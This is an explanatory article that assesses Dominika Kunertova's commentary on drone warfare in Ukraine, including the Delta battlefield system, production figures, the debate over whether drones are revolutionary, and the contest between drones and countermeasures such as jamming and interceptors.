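# Dominika Kunertova's War on the Rocks commentary on drone warfare and military innovation

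## What did Kunertova argue in War on the Rocks?

Dominika Kunertova is a political scientist from Slovakia who studies military drones and how armed forces adopt new technology. War on the Rocks is an American online publication on defence and foreign policy for people who work in the field. In June 2025, more than three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its editors asked four experts to name an advantage that either side held in drone warfare. Their answers appeared on 10 June in *Russian and Ukrainian Advantages in Drone Warfare* (Kunertova, Pettyjohn and colleagues, 2025). Kunertova credited Ukraine with two strategic advantages, its allies and its ingenuity. She then described how Ukraine combines its drones, and the satellites, sensors and software that connect them.

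Her answer is seven sentences long, which leaves no room for evidence. War on the Rocks keeps most of the panel for paying members, but her part is open to everyone. A search under her name finds no other commentary on the site. She explains her reasoning in longer work for other publishers, chiefly a 2023 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and an April 2025 paper for King's College London.

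According to the Atlantic Council's *Dominika Kunertova* profile, Kunertova worked on strategic foresight at NATO's Allied Command Transformation in Norfolk, Virginia, and on military capabilities at the alliance's Brussels headquarters. She has also held research posts in Denmark and at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and is a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. During a 2025–2026 fellowship at Harvard, she studied the deliberate use of technology hype in foreign policy, according to the Belfer Center's *Dominika Kunertova* page.

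Kunertova is not a drone enthusiast. In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog*, a book chapter on the war in Ukraine, she and Herzog conclude that in land warfare new technologies "are rarely determinative of victory or defeat".

### The kinds of drone

The word "drone" covers machines with very little in common. Cameron Tracy, a weapons researcher at Berkeley, made this point in the Texas National Security Review podcast *Beyond the Hype* (2026) and credited it to a 2023 article by Kunertova. Tracy said most analysts had been thinking about big, expensive, Predator-style aircraft, but the war brought masses of small, cheap drones instead.

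Large armed drones, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 or the American MQ-9 Reaper, are reusable, aircraft-sized machines that carry missiles. FPV (first-person view) drones are small and fast. The pilot steers an FPV drone through a live camera feed, usually straight into the target with an explosive charge on board. Most FPV drones depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A fibre-optic drone avoids this by sending its signal through a thin cable that unwinds behind it as it flies.

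A one-way attack drone is any drone that destroys itself when it strikes. Most FPV drones are one-way attack drones, and so is the long-range Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. A loitering munition, such as the Russian Lancet, is a one-way attack drone that can circle over an area until a target appears. Interceptors are cheap drones that destroy other drones in the air. Surveillance drones carry cameras and find targets for the others. There are also drone boats, and ground drones on wheels or tracks.

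The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) gives an example of the mix of drones at the front. In the summer of 2025, one Russian army's plan allotted its strike crews 560 drones a day: 360 ordinary copter-type FPV drones, 111 fibre-optic ones and 89 small fixed-wing ones. The allotment included no large armed drones.

### Allies and ingenuity

Neither of the two advantages Kunertova named is a drone, although a drone attack was the occasion for the panel. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine struck several air bases deep inside Russia in an operation known as Spider's Web. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), Ukrainian agents spent 18 months preparing, smuggled 117 FPV drones into Russia in crates, drove them thousands of miles by truck and flew them into parked bombers and radar aircraft. Both armies use up FPV drones by the thousand,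 but Russia had not anticipated that Ukraine would deliver them by truck.

Kunertova compared this sort of inventiveness to *SAS: Rogue Heroes*, a British television drama about the irregular soldiers who founded the Special Air Service in the Second World War. The comparison is apt partly because much of the ingenuity came from outside the regular army, a point she had no space to develop. Volunteers began the software that now runs Ukraine's drone operations. One of them, Yaroslav Honchar, told Méheut and Konovalova (2026) for the New York Times report *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* that the army resisted it for years and kept using paper maps. The number of Ukrainian drone manufacturers also grew from seven in 2022 to at least 500 in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

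Kunertova also wrote that Ukraine has "better allies than Russia's circle of frenemies", meaning partners who are half friends and half rivals. This claim is harder to assess because she did not list what the allies contribute, though some of it is easy to find. Honchar said that NATO paid for the volunteers' software, and Ukraine keeps its military data on servers abroad, where Russian missiles cannot reach them.

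Ukraine also depends on foreign aid and suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, from June 2026, describes Western aid as uneven and exposed to politics, and calls suppliers such as the satellite internet service Starlink and China's manufacturers "mercurial". Ukraine has reduced its reliance on China. Nearly all its drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, but only about 38 percent did by 2025.

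Satellite links have proved harder to replace. In November, Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that speed restrictions on Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink, again covered all Ukrainian-held territory and the front line. The restrictions hampered helicopter crews hunting Shaheds and the jet interceptors sent after faster drones. Every mission that used the service had reportedly failed after three days. SpaceX, which runs both networks, is a company and not an ally, but that makes little difference to a crew that has lost its connection. Kunertova herself listed two-way satellite communication among the things that make Ukraine's drones valuable.

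Russia's frenemies have been useful to it. The Washington Examiner's *America should work fast and establish drone dominance* notes that China and Iran have supplied Russia with materials for its weapons. Ukraine's allies do seem better for building a connected, inventive force, but Russia's partners have served it well enough for stockpiling drones.

### Drones that work together

Kunertova also wrote that Ukraine comes close to a robotic version of what NATO militaries call "multi-domain operations", in which forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks act together. In one of her examples, surveillance and attack drones work with drone boats to make an area too dangerous for the enemy to enter. In the other, armed ground vehicles attack together with one-way attack drones.

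There is good evidence that Ukraine can coordinate such a mixture. *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a NATO-led exercise in Portugal in September 2024 in which the Ukrainian navy used one system to run more than fifty uncrewed vehicles underwater, on the water, on land and in the air. However, the Ukrainians did not face serious jamming during the exercise.

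Kunertova claimed only "progress" on land, which was about right. In 2025 the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, found ground drones attacking, carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. It also found that their remote gun turrets needed very skilled operators, because the guns jammed and lost alignment. Use has since grown a great deal. *The Future of Ukraine's Drone Democracy* (2026), a news digest by Byoviral, includes a Ukrainska Pravda headline reporting over 100,000 ground-drone missions for the year to August. That figure covers missions of all kinds, but Kunertova was writing about armed ones.

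She also wrote that drones are standard equipment in Ukrainian units and that they compensate for a shortage of people and artillery. The first claim is uncontroversial. Stacie Pettyjohn, a fellow member of the panel, told The Cipher Brief that no ground formation goes out without them. The second claim needs more care. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* says that drones have complemented artillery, tanks and infantry but replaced none of them. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that relying too heavily on drones has caused Ukraine serious problems. Kunertova's claim is compatible with both papers if it means that drones make up part of the shortage, but it would be wrong if it meant that Ukraine no longer needs the soldiers and guns.

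### What Delta does

Kunertova ended by arguing that satellite links, connected sensors and "data fusion" (merging many streams of information into one picture) "radically increase the wartime value of Ukraine's drones". She added that Russia was struggling to build anything like Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system.

Delta is essentially a shared digital map. Méheut and Konovalova watched a Ukrainian regiment use it from an underground command post. A drone's camera picked up a Russian soldier running along a line of trees. A duty officer typed in the coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map where every nearby unit could see it. Within minutes, three attack drones were on their way. The first missed, so the officer passed the location and the video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

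The older method is slower because reports must go up the chain of command before anyone can order a strike. A first-hand account from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the American version, in which a sensor sends up a report, an intelligence section checks it, a headquarters ranks it, another cell picks a weapon, and the order goes back down. During that delay, the target vehicle can drive away. With Delta, the crew that sees the target and the crew that hits it can work from the same map even if they belong to different units.

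A network can make a drone more valuable without changing the drone itself. Connecting a surveillance drone to Delta makes it useful to every armed crew within range, not just the people who launched it, and the next crew can learn something even from a missed shot.

The CSIS paper on Delta details the applications that developers have added to the map over the years. Drone crews book their flights in Mission Control, which looks like a spreadsheet, so that they do not jam one another or compete for the same radio frequencies. They were using it to plan around 106,000 missions a month. Another application distinguishes friendly drones from hostile ones. Vezha streams drone video to analysts, and Avengers, an AI program, searches drone footage for military equipment. In September 2024 the defence ministry reported that Avengers was making about 12,000 detections a week.

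The defence ministry took Delta over from the volunteers in 2023, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024. Two months after the panel, Ukraine's defence minister announced a decree to put it in place at every level of the armed forces, Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become 'only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that before Delta, the first artillery rounds came at least 20 minutes after a unit reported an enemy position, and that they now come after three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and it covers only artillery. A 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia also suggests that Delta helps. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta with them, and the drone side put two battalions out of action in a day, in simulation. But the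 specialists also had years of combat experience, so we can't tell from the exercise how much of the result was due to the software.

Kunertova's verdict that Russia "struggles to catch up" needs some updating, because Russia is no longer as far behind Ukraine as that suggests. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Moscow has stopped prioritizing a single, comprehensive command system and is moving step by step towards the software its troops need. Moscow has also set common technical standards, which could let the separate systems work together later. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats software that selects targets and directs drones as something both armies already have in the field. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told the New York Times in August 2026 that Russia was developing an equivalent to Delta but that Ukraine still had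 an edge.

### Pettyjohn's answer

Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, told the panel that one Russian advantage was the ability to scale up production of every type of drone. She granted that Ukraine had built more drones in 2024, some 2.5 million. But a Ukrainian soldier had told her that most of them were "hamburger", meaning mass-produced FPV drones that were made of cheap parts and easy for the Russians to counter. Russia, meanwhile, was making more FPV drones and sending more jam-resistant fibre-optic ones to the front.

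Pettyjohn's argument doesn't contradict Kunertova's, because Pettyjohn was writing about output and Kunertova about organisation. Doubling drone production doesn't in itself get sightings to crews any sooner, nor does a better map increase production. Both arguments are supported by the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account of the war, in which Ukraine usually innovates first, then Russia copies the idea and often scales it more effectively.

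Production figures since then mostly support Pettyjohn. Vladimir Putin claimed 1.4 million drones for 2024. Ukrainian military intelligence believes Russia plans 7.3 million FPV drones alone for 2026, according to the Washington Examiner, which would be a fivefold increase in two years. The Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine made 4 million drones in 2025 and planned 7 million for 2026, a little under three times its 2024 total. Kryzhanivska reports a budget for buying 9 million. The Russian figure for 2026 deserves some caution because it is an enemy's estimate of a plan, but even half that number would be a large increase.

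Russia has scaled up methods as well as machines, which the division between organisation and output overlooks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes one such method, a scheme that divides the front into sectors and assigns drone crews to each. One Russian army tried it in the summer of 2025. By the end of the summer the whole Center Group of Forces was using it, and by the autumn that group had about 1,700 drone crews. Russia also expanded elite drone units such as Rubicon. Kunertova had counted organisation in Ukraine's favour, but these organisational changes helped Russia narrow the gap in 2025, without producing a breakthrough at the front.

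### Did Ukraine keep its lead?

Ukraine has not held its drone edge without interruption. Six months after the panel, Kirichenko (2025) argued that Russia had learned from Ukraine and was now winning the drone war. In the spring of 2026, after a trip to the front, the military analyst Michael Kofman still thought Ukraine had lost its edge, though he found it doing better than expected, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya.

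Assessments then became more favourable to Ukraine. In April, *New drones are giving Ukraine a battlefield advantage* (Ma, 2026) reported that new Ukrainian models were helping at the front and wrecking Russia's oil industry. The Council on Foreign Relations article said in June that drones had reversed the Russian gains of 2025, largely because Ukraine could now strike supply lines thirty to one hundred kilometres behind the front. By July, Kofman was discussing the change in War on the Rocks itself. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, an episode by Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026), starts from the premise that Ukrainian drones at all ranges had shifted the war's momentum.

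Russia also had new jet-powered attack drones, and nearly half of them were getting past Ukraine's defences at the start of that summer, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026). By December Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of them, its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, told reporters (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation".

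## How far have drones changed the war in Ukraine?

Both armies have worked hard for the lead in drones. Kunertova (2023) gave her fullest assessment of what that lead is worth in *The war in Ukraine shows the game-changing effect of drones depends on...*, written early that year, when the full-scale invasion was a year old and the media were calling each new drone a game-changer. She argued that the effect depends on the area of warfare. Large drones had changed air power very little, but small drones had considerably changed how soldiers on the ground find and hit targets.

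Kunertova concluded that drones' contribution to the war was "evolutionary, not revolutionary", for three reasons. Large and small drones do different jobs, and the large ones need uncontested airspace. Drones had helped most by spotting targets rather than destroying them. They also cannot capture territory. She was describing the first year of the war, before FPV drones came to dominate the front, so her findings need checking against later events.

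### The Bayraktar's short career

Before the invasion, Ukraine bought up to two dozen Bayraktar TB2s, large drones that can strike from an altitude of 7 kilometres. In the first weeks TB2s halted Russian convoys, and Ukrainians wrote songs about the drones. But Ukraine lost almost all of them within months, according to Meduza (2025), a Russian news site, because large strike drones could not survive among so many medium-range air defences. Kunertova (2025) adds in *Embracing Drone Diversity*, a paper for King's College London, that Ukraine then limited the TB2 to short reconnaissance flights and left close support of the troops to small drones.

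The TB2 had become well known in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used it to destroy Armenian tanks. Kunertova attributes that success to Azerbaijan's early control of the air, which Ukraine never had. That control let Azerbaijan's drones stay out of reach of Armenian short- and medium-range defences.

Drones also get credit for things that other weapons did. The Council on Foreign Relations article says a drone boat sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in 2022. According to Kunertova, TB2 drones distracted the ship's air defences and Neptune anti-ship missiles sank it.

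Kunertova was right about the TB2, but her distinction between drones as air power and drones as ammunition has held up less well. By the spring of 2026, cheap one-way attack drones were hitting fuel depots, command posts and supply lorries 20 to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. Militaries used to rely on aircraft and expensive missiles for such attacks, which they call interdiction. Ukraine's drones were also attacking air defences, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, claimed they had hit at least 129 systems by mid-May. Reuters could not verify that figure (*Ukrainian mid-range strikes deal double blow to Russia's war effort*, 2026). Drones have therefore become a form of air power over Ukraine, though mostly through the use of many expendable machines rather than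 the large armed drones that Western air forces had in mind.

### From half an hour to a few minutes

To hit a target with artillery, someone has to find it, work out its position and pass that to the gunners. Someone then has to watch where the shells land and call in corrections until one hits. Without a drone, scouts must get close enough to watch, or the gunners fire without seeing the target or where their shells land. With a small drone overhead, its crew can find the target, locate it and correct the fire using one camera, without waiting for a scout to reach a viewpoint.

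Citing figures from a 2022 RUSI report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, Kunertova credits small drones with cutting the targeting cycle from about half an hour to between three and five minutes. The Ukrainian officer who described a very similar improvement to the New York Times credited Delta, the shared battlefield map. Both may be right, since drones are used to find targets and Delta to share their locations, but it would be a mistake to add the two time savings together.

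Kunertova called the change evolutionary because drones were doing an old job better. They were already guiding artillery and acting as decoys in the 1960s, on a much smaller scale. The new development was that an ordinary infantry unit could have its own view from the air.

Since then small drones have gone from finding most of the targets to destroying them as well. The estimates for 2026 are close together:

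- The Kyiv Independent attributes around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small drones.
- The Council on Foreign Relations gives 75 to 85 percent, but only for the "kill zone", the strip on either side of the front where drones threaten anything that moves.
- The Atlantic Council says that Ukrainian drones caused about three-quarters of Russian casualties over the past year.

These figures may overstate the role of drones. Much of the information comes from Ukraine, and drones film their own strikes, which probably makes their victims easier to count than those of shells or mines. Artillery may also have driven a soldier out of a trench before a drone hit him in the open. Still, the figures would have to be very wrong for drones' true share of casualties to be below half.

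Artillery now looks inefficient compared with FPV drones. In one sector in February 2026, artillery units had a "targeting efficiency" of 0.5 to 1.5 percent, against 50 to 60 percent for FPV units, according to figures that the Irregular Warfare Center took from a Ukrainian drone operator. A drone operator is not a neutral judge of artillery, and a hit rate doesn't measure other effects of shelling, such as suppressing enemy troops. Still, Kunertova's ranking of spotting above striking fits the war as it was in 2023. It was already doubtful by 2025, when she wrote that drones have their most powerful effect in correcting artillery fire.

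### Can drones take ground?

Kunertova makes her third claim most fully in the 2025 paper. She writes that drones can delay an offensive, destroy infrastructure and intimidate troops, but that they lack the firepower "to take territory or destroy strongholds" and cannot win back what an army has lost.

In February 2026, Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes largely to drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks...* (2026) describes how such attacks worked. Ukrainian drones first targeted Russian drone crews, their launch sites and their supply roads. Then, according to a Russian military blogger, Ukraine launched 300 to 400 drones at once over one small sector. With the Russian drones suppressed, armoured vehicles could drive into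 an area where they would not have survived a year earlier. In March, some reached 19 kilometres behind known Russian positions.

Soldiers took the ground, so Kunertova's claim holds, but it doesn't show that drones are of minor importance. Artillery and bombers can't hold a village either, and they aren't considered minor weapons. The drones' importance depends on whether the infantry could have advanced without them, and in this case it probably could not have.

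Drones were only part of the explanation. The Institute for the Study of War also credits better planning, a new corps structure and wider use of Delta. On 1 February SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, which disrupted their command, though Ukraine had begun the operation at least three days earlier.

The defensive effect of drones is easier to see. In May 2026 the kill zone reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line, and neither side could gather large numbers of troops or vehicles within 30 kilometres of it. Russia had come to attack mainly by infiltration, sending one to three infantrymen at a time to creep past Ukrainian positions and meet up behind them. Excluding ground that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated, Russia's advance fell from 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026.

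Infiltration leaves the two sides' positions mixed together, so it is hard to tell who holds what. For April 2026, the Institute for the Study of War found a net Russian loss of 116 square kilometres, while the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState counted a Russian gain of 141. Estimates for November also differed. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) gives the institute's figure as a Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres, but Kostenko (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site DSnews that Ukraine had won back 88.

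All of these numbers are small compared with the territory Russia holds, which is roughly a fifth of Ukraine, or well over 100,000 square kilometres. Even if Ukraine regained 116 square kilometres every month, it would need more than seventy years to recover all of it.

### The case for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, thinks "evolutionary" badly understates what has happened. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) argues that a revolution happens only when established ways of fighting stop producing the results armies expect, so that an army which carries on as before can no longer compete. Impressive new weapons are not enough. Railways and the telegraph fail this test because they transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but left the basic logic of battle unchanged.

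He argues that drones pass, for two main reasons. One is that Ukraine makes accurate weapons cheaply and by the million, so it no longer has to choose between precision and quantity. Western armies, by contrast, have relied since the 1991 Gulf War on small numbers of very accurate and very expensive weapons. He adds that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties.

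The other reason is that control of the air over Ukraine has split into layers. Western doctrine treats the sky more or less as one space, where defeating the enemy's aircraft and air defences allows your own troops to move. Over Ukraine, an air force might clear the upper layers and still be unable to stop small drones flying a hundred metres above the ground, in what Kunertova and others call the air littoral. Troops gathering below for an attack would still lose people before they met any enemy infantry.

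Zagorodnyuk also answers common objections. He agrees that armies still need tanks and artillery, but notes that earlier military revolutions didn't make every older weapon redundant either. Some Western officers and arms makers dismiss drones as a poor man's air force, and he grants that shortages first pushed Ukraine towards them. But he points out that Iran's Shahed drones have since caused serious trouble for American forces and their allies in the Middle East, which have plenty of aircraft.

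Zagorodnyuk's case is strong, and on how armies fight it is more convincing than Kunertova's "evolutionary". Its weak point is the claim that the old doctrine has failed. Ukraine's attacks in 2026 followed a fairly traditional sequence of suppressing air defences, cutting supply lines and then sending in armour, with drones doing much of the work that aircraft would do in a NATO plan. If that keeps working, armies will have to win control of the lowest layer of air before they move, which is a big change, but much of the doctrine would still apply. It may not keep working, and the Institute for the Study of War found that neither army could yet manoeuvre on a large scale. Zagorodnyuk himself accepts that people rarely recognise such revolutions at the time.

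### Do drones decide wars?

Kunertova and Zagorodnyuk disagree less than their wording suggests. Kunertova doesn't deny that drones have changed life at the front, and Zagorodnyuk thinks they favour the defender for now and doesn't claim that they win wars. The word "revolution" conflates three claims, which are that drones cause most of the losses, that they change how armies fight, and that they decide wars. The first is almost certainly true. The second is also fairly clear, since infantry attack in twos and threes, and a Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that Russian units have had to move their depots from 60–80 kilometres behind the front to 100 or more.

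Kunertova has been consistent on this question. In another 2025 article, *Learning the Right Lessons*, she wrote that drones are "not a silver-bullet solution for achieving strategic victories". Fried (2025) takes a similar position from a French perspective in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, calling the change a "tactical revolution" but doubting its strategic impact.

So far, events in the war support them. In early November 2026 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia had lost the initiative across the front as a whole, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). This is a major reversal from 2025, but Ukraine has not broken through. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) considered it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run its course, but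 also recorded no Ukrainian gains in the last week of November. The Council on Foreign Relations article doubts that better drones will make a settlement more likely while Putin refuses to negotiate.

A successful strike on Russia's economy can still fail to achieve its aim. In April, strikes forced Russia to cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, according to a Reuters analysis cited by the Kyiv Independent. Russian oil revenue was still higher than a year earlier because the war in Iran had pushed up the price.

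Drones could most plausibly decide this war by exhausting the Russian army. Russia's monthly casualties had reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December 2025, and Ukraine estimated a record 68,104 Russian losses for November 2026. That figure comes from Russia's enemy, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that it doesn't show how many of them died. But if it is roughly right, Russia can't sustain such losses indefinitely, and drones could stop its offensive for good without capturing anything. Russia could also order a new mobilisation, which Smart and Pfarrer think its losses are making more likely. In that case, drones would have forced a painful decision on Putin but not settled the war.

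### "Tactical rather than radical"

In the introduction to her 2025 paper, Kunertova writes that developments in drones "are changing the character of warfare". This is in some tension with the conclusion, where she calls their effects "tactical rather than radical".

The two statements are compatible if we read them as answering different questions. Military writers usually distinguish the character of war, meaning how people fight, from its nature, meaning what war is. The character changes with each generation of weapons, and can change a great deal without altering who wins. Kunertova seems to have this in mind, because she writes in her next sentence that drones "are not revolutionary in shaping war outcomes".

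The phrase "tactical rather than radical" is still unfortunate because a change can be both: "tactical" describes the level at which it happens and "radical" describes its size. Driving massed troops out of a strip tens of kilometres wide is a radical change in tactics. Kunertova's evidence was also old by 2025. She cites her own 2023 article for the phrase and a February 2024 commentary by Paul Lushenko for the sentence about outcomes.

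Neither could cover the strikes of 2026. In May, Ukrainian drones were attacking lorries on the highway that links Russia to occupied Crimea, more than 160 kilometres from the front, and the occupation authorities restricted civilian lorry traffic there. Such attacks have effects at the operational level, the level of a whole campaign, which lies between tactics and strategy. Kunertova's judgement about outcomes still stands, but "tactical" is too narrow a description of what drones now do.

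## Why do drones and the defences against them keep overtaking each other?

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept an advantage in drones for long, because every kind of drone depends on something the enemy can attack. Designers can remove one weakness, such as a radio link, but the change usually makes the drone more expensive or heavier, or creates another weakness. In her 2025 paper, Kunertova reports that the software in a Ukrainian drone works for only about two weeks before Russia adapts its countermeasures.

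Commercial quadcopters were the first drones to spread along the front. Volunteers then built FPV drones from racing-drone parts for less than $500 each, compared with about $600 for a basic US Army mortar round. Existing air defences could do little against such small, low-flying machines. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine*, from July 2026, describes radar as almost useless for detecting FPV drones.

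The weak point of early FPV drones was the radio link. It carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, and anyone nearby with the right receiver may pick up the signals. The early drones sent analogue video. An enemy who tuned in could watch the camera feed and see what the drone was about to hit, according to an interviewee quoted by Molloy in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre.

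The signal can also reveal the position of the drone's operators, whom Molloy describes as the most valuable targets on the battlefield. Kunertova warns in the 2025 paper that basic hand-held sensors can locate a unit, and she calls drone signatures "the new cigarette in the trenches", since a lit cigarette could draw enemy fire at night. When Russia began tracking Ukrainian troops' Chinese-made Mavic quadcopters with a detection system called AeroScope, the troops wrote new software to hide from it. Crews now also place their antennas away from the pilot.

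### Jamming and changing frequency

A jammer transmits on the drone's frequency strongly enough to drown out the pilot's commands. Jamming worked well at first because most drones used the same few frequencies. In 2022 Russia's jammers were large and mounted on trucks. During 2023 both sides' jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a report by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French institute Ifri.

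Electronic warfare can also severely disrupt satellite navigation. The same report says that Russian interference cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70 percent to 6 percent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive.

But a jammer's maximum radius is only about 10 kilometres, according to Kunertova's 2023 Bulletin article, so an army would need jammers across the whole theatre of war. Jammers also disrupt friendly drones, and their transmissions make them easy to find and destroy.

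Jammers also cover only a narrow range of frequencies, so pilots can move outside it. In 2023 FPV drones mostly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. By 2025 they were using frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, and many had digital links that hop between frequencies. Molloy found that neither the number of jammers nor their coverage had kept up. Kunertova points out in the 2025 paper that an attacker can also fly each drone on a different frequency. Still, a new frequency protects a drone only until the enemy finds it and adjusts the jammers.

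Citing a Reuters report from July 2024, Kunertova says that intense jamming can reduce the hit rate of FPV drones to between 30 and 50 percent. If each drone costs $500, for example, a hit costs an average of $1,000 at a 50 percent hit rate and about $1,670 at 30 percent, both low prices for destroying an armoured vehicle.

Kunertova adds that protective equipment can raise the price of a drone by thousands of dollars. Suppose it raises the price from $500 to $2,500. Even if the protected drone never misses, its purchase cost per hit is lower only when unprotected drones hit less than 20 percent of the time, since at 20 percent they also cost $2,500 per hit. If the protected drone hits 80 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 16 percent.

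So it can make sense to keep flying cheap drones into heavy jamming and accept that most will fail. But that cost calculation leaves out the crew's time, the danger of staying in position for another launch, and the chance that the target escapes after a miss. A crew with only one shot at an important target may well prefer the expensive drone.

### Avoiding the radio link

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link for the enemy to jam or trace. It can also fly down stairwells and into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose contact. Some crews send one ahead to destroy the enemy's jammer so that ordinary FPV drones can follow.

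One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 at the time. Russia was quicker to use these drones on a large scale. In January 2026 they typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and later reports describe Russian ones reaching 65.

The cable's heavy spool reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry and makes it slower and clumsier, and the cable can snag on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could spot the drones and shoot them down with shotguns. Ukrainian units have also put up rotating barriers of barbed wire to cut the cables. Because there is no radio signal to detect, defenders listen for the motors with microphones and search with infrared lights and cameras, which can pick out a drone at around a kilometre.

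Another way round jamming is to let the drone steer itself for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or the terrain often cuts the link. The pilot chooses a target, then a small computer with a camera takes over. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast in the image, while more advanced ones can tell one type of object from another. Kostiuk and colleagues note that engineers have to tune each system to a particular model of drone, so crews can't swap systems between models in the field. These drones are still radio-controlled for most of their flight, and the enemy may find their crews before the computer takes over.

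### Interceptors, guns and layers

Once jamming can no longer stop a drone, defenders have to destroy it physically. Interceptor drones are the most successful new way to do this, at least against larger drones. Radar finds the target and a crew flies the interceptor towards it, using a camera for the final approach. Some interceptors ram the target, while others carry explosives, fire shotguns or drop nets. One Ukrainian brigade credits interceptors with a third of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine.

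Interceptors depend heavily on radar. Without it, operators struggle to find targets at long range in darkness or fog. Interceptors also have a short range, and crews need different models for fast Shaheds and slow reconnaissance drones. Since March 2026, Ukraine has used a remote-control system that lets a pilot sit hundreds of kilometres from the interceptor. This protects the pilot but doesn't extend the interceptor's range.

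Guns fire much cheaper ammunition, but they are hard to aim because a drone flying low may be visible for only a fraction of a second. An army can fire hundreds of cheap rounds at it or use more expensive shells that explode near it. Either way, the army needs many gun crews, since each covers a small area. Guns became less useful against long-range drones when Russia introduced jet-powered ones that can fly at up to 500 kilometres an hour.

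Lasers and microwave weapons cost little more per shot than the electricity they use. Lasers burn through a drone's components but need a large power supply and time between shots, and bad weather or smoke weakens the beam. Microwaves damage electronics and can hit many drones at once. An American system, Leonidas, brought down 49 in one test. According to Meduza, armies had tried some lasers in combat by July 2026 but no microwave weapons, which might also disable friendly equipment. Kunertova suggested in 2025 that such weapons might become the answer to AI-guided drones, but Meduza considers mass deployment a long way off.

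No single weapon is good enough, so she recommends a layered defence. In one American plan she describes, an outer ring of electronic warfare would mislead incoming drones, microwaves would damage those that got closer, and missiles or machine guns would shoot down the rest. If 100 drones met three layers that each stopped half of what reached them, 12 or 13 would get through. But if all 100 were fibre-optic drones, the outer ring would stop none of them and 25 would get through. The layers therefore need to work in different ways, so that one design change doesn't defeat several of them at once.

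Layered defences also need shared information. Ukraine has fixed thousands of microphones to towers and utility poles, with software that recognises the sound of a Shahed's engine. The detections go into a command system that directs mobile gun crews, so each crew doesn't have to search the sky on its own. Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones is another problem. Kunertova gives the example of a drone that killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in 2024. An American drone was returning at the same time, and the defenders either mistook the attacker for a friendly aircraft or hesitated.

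### Does cost still favour the attacker?

In the 2025 paper, Kunertova writes that "the cost ratio strongly favours the offence" and describes defenders firing multi-million-dollar missiles at drones worth a few hundred dollars. This exaggerates the usual mismatch, because drones that cheap are mostly FPV drones used at the front, where soldiers rely on jammers, nets and guns. In Ukraine, defenders mostly fired the expensive missiles at Shaheds, which cost tens of thousands of dollars.

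In her 2023 Bulletin article, Kunertova put the price of a Shahed at roughly $20,000 and wrote that Ukraine was intercepting more than 80 percent of them. At exactly 80 percent, Russia must launch five Shaheds, costing about $100,000, for each one that gets through, and Ukraine must intercept the other four.

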